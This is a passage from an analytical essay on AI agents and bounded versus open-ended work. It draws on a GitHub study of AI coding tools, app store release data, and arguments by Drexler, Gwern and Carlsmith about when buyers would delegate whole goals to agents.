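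Freelancers are partly paid this way. A video editor's client usually pays for the video regardless of later sales, and takes on the risk that nobody watches it. Such work can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, while only one or two people decide whether it is acceptable. The two benchmarks support Drexler's claim that a great deal of valuable work comes in bounded pieces. They can't show what share of all paid work is bounded, because their designers selected jobs that end in a file.

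### More code and the same number of users

If agents supply closed work cheaply, the value might move to whatever they don't supply. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this shift in software. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on who used AI tools. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks.

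There were three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and return a proposed change. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three.

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | about 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
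| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The contrast between 180% and 30% somewhat overstates the gap between commits and releases, because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which had no way to publish a release. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The effect on releases also varied among the interactive agents. Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues warn that Claude Code's users may simply be more sophisticated programmers.

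Other evidence suggests that even 30% may be slightly too high. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that software packages created after ChatGPT appeared had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages created in 2014. But the number had already reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools, perhaps because developers had automated their testing and publishing. A comparison with developers from a year earlier could reflect a little of that older trend.

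Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, fitting pieces together and making design decisions. They estimate that neither can easily replace the other. With their estimates, if output at one stage grows by a factor of *G* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

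(0.75*G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Ten times as much code then yields only 59% more finished files, and a million times as much yields hardly more. There are five such stages between lines of code and releases. If nothing else changed, unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9%.

Most of the loss in the table comes before the stages where work is judged by its outcome. The largest drop is between lines of code and files, and some of it may reflect AI's wordier code. The next stages depend on a developer or a few colleagues to check the changes and decide whether to publish them. This human work has a narrow footprint, and no customer has seen the software yet. The interactive and autonomous agents already help with some of this work, and Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the later stages.

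The app stores are better evidence about customers. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the total ratings or downloads for each month's new releases, counted over their first three months, didn't rise in any of the stores. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

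Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in taking the growing share of ignored apps as evidence that people aren't finding apps that suit them better. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of new apps with that many ratings would still rise by a third. Some people may be better served even though total use is flat.

The flat total has two main explanations, and the data can't separate them. The extra apps may be poor, because code is now so easy to produce that people publish apps nobody needs. Or the apps may be good, but people have limited time to find and try new ones. Agents might fix the first problem by testing and polishing the apps, which is mostly closed work, but they can't fix the second by working inside a folder. The data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies,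 where a buyer may have asked for the program before anyone wrote it.

### Whether buyers will hand over the rest

Suppose a project needs 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of deciding what to build, reviewing it and finding customers. If agents do the coding instantly, the project finishes five times as fast, and people do all the remaining work. By Gwern's argument, buyers will try to automate those 20 hours next. Similarly, in the model of Demirer and colleagues, an agent that raised releases by 10% through better work at the final stage would increase output more than one that wrote unlimited code.

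This incentive would remain even if total use stayed flat. If a category of apps stays at a million downloads, an agent that raises one app's share from 1% to 2% brings that app's maker 10,000 more downloads. Every rival has the same reason to buy such an agent. App makers would then pay for whatever is best at winning people over, which is the competition that worries Drexler. To do well in that competition, an agent needs a goal that includes strangers' choices and rivals' moves.

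People could instead keep those 20 hours and use cheap closed work to get more out of them. A marketer who used to commission one version of a sign-up page can now ask for 40, test five with real customers and drop the rest. Each page is a small closed task for an agent, while the marketer keeps responsibility for the goal that depends on the public. Carlsmith's imaginary adviser, which cares only about how one person rates its next suggestion, works in much the same way. Drexler expects senior people to insist on keeping their authority because the risks of delegating grow and the benefits shrink as decisions get higher-level. Claude Code records fit this pattern so far, with users making most of the planning decisions.

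Buying in bulk is also limited because somebody has to look at the 40 pages, and at some point the marketer will ask an agent to choose the best five. If the company keeps adjusting that agent based on later sales, customers gradually become part of the agent's causal footprint, even though nobody decided to put an agent in charge of marketing.

The market evidence fits buyers purchasing work in bulk better than it fits them handing over whole businesses. Vendors mostly charge for long tasks by seat or by usage, and when they charge by outcome, the outcome is usually about as small as a single conversation or order. But this is weak evidence about what buyers want, because they can't buy what doesn't work yet. When Andon Labs gave agents 15 real businesses to run, all 15 lost money, so a vendor paid a share of the profits would have earned nothing.

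The agents with the widest goals may also be missing from price lists. A company whose agent could reliably earn money in open markets would have little reason to rent it out for a monthly fee, just as a successful trading firm doesn't sell its trading program. It could run the agent itself and keep the profits. Demand for Gwern's money pump might then take the form of AI companies and investment funds opening their own businesses, with no outside buyer to set the terms.
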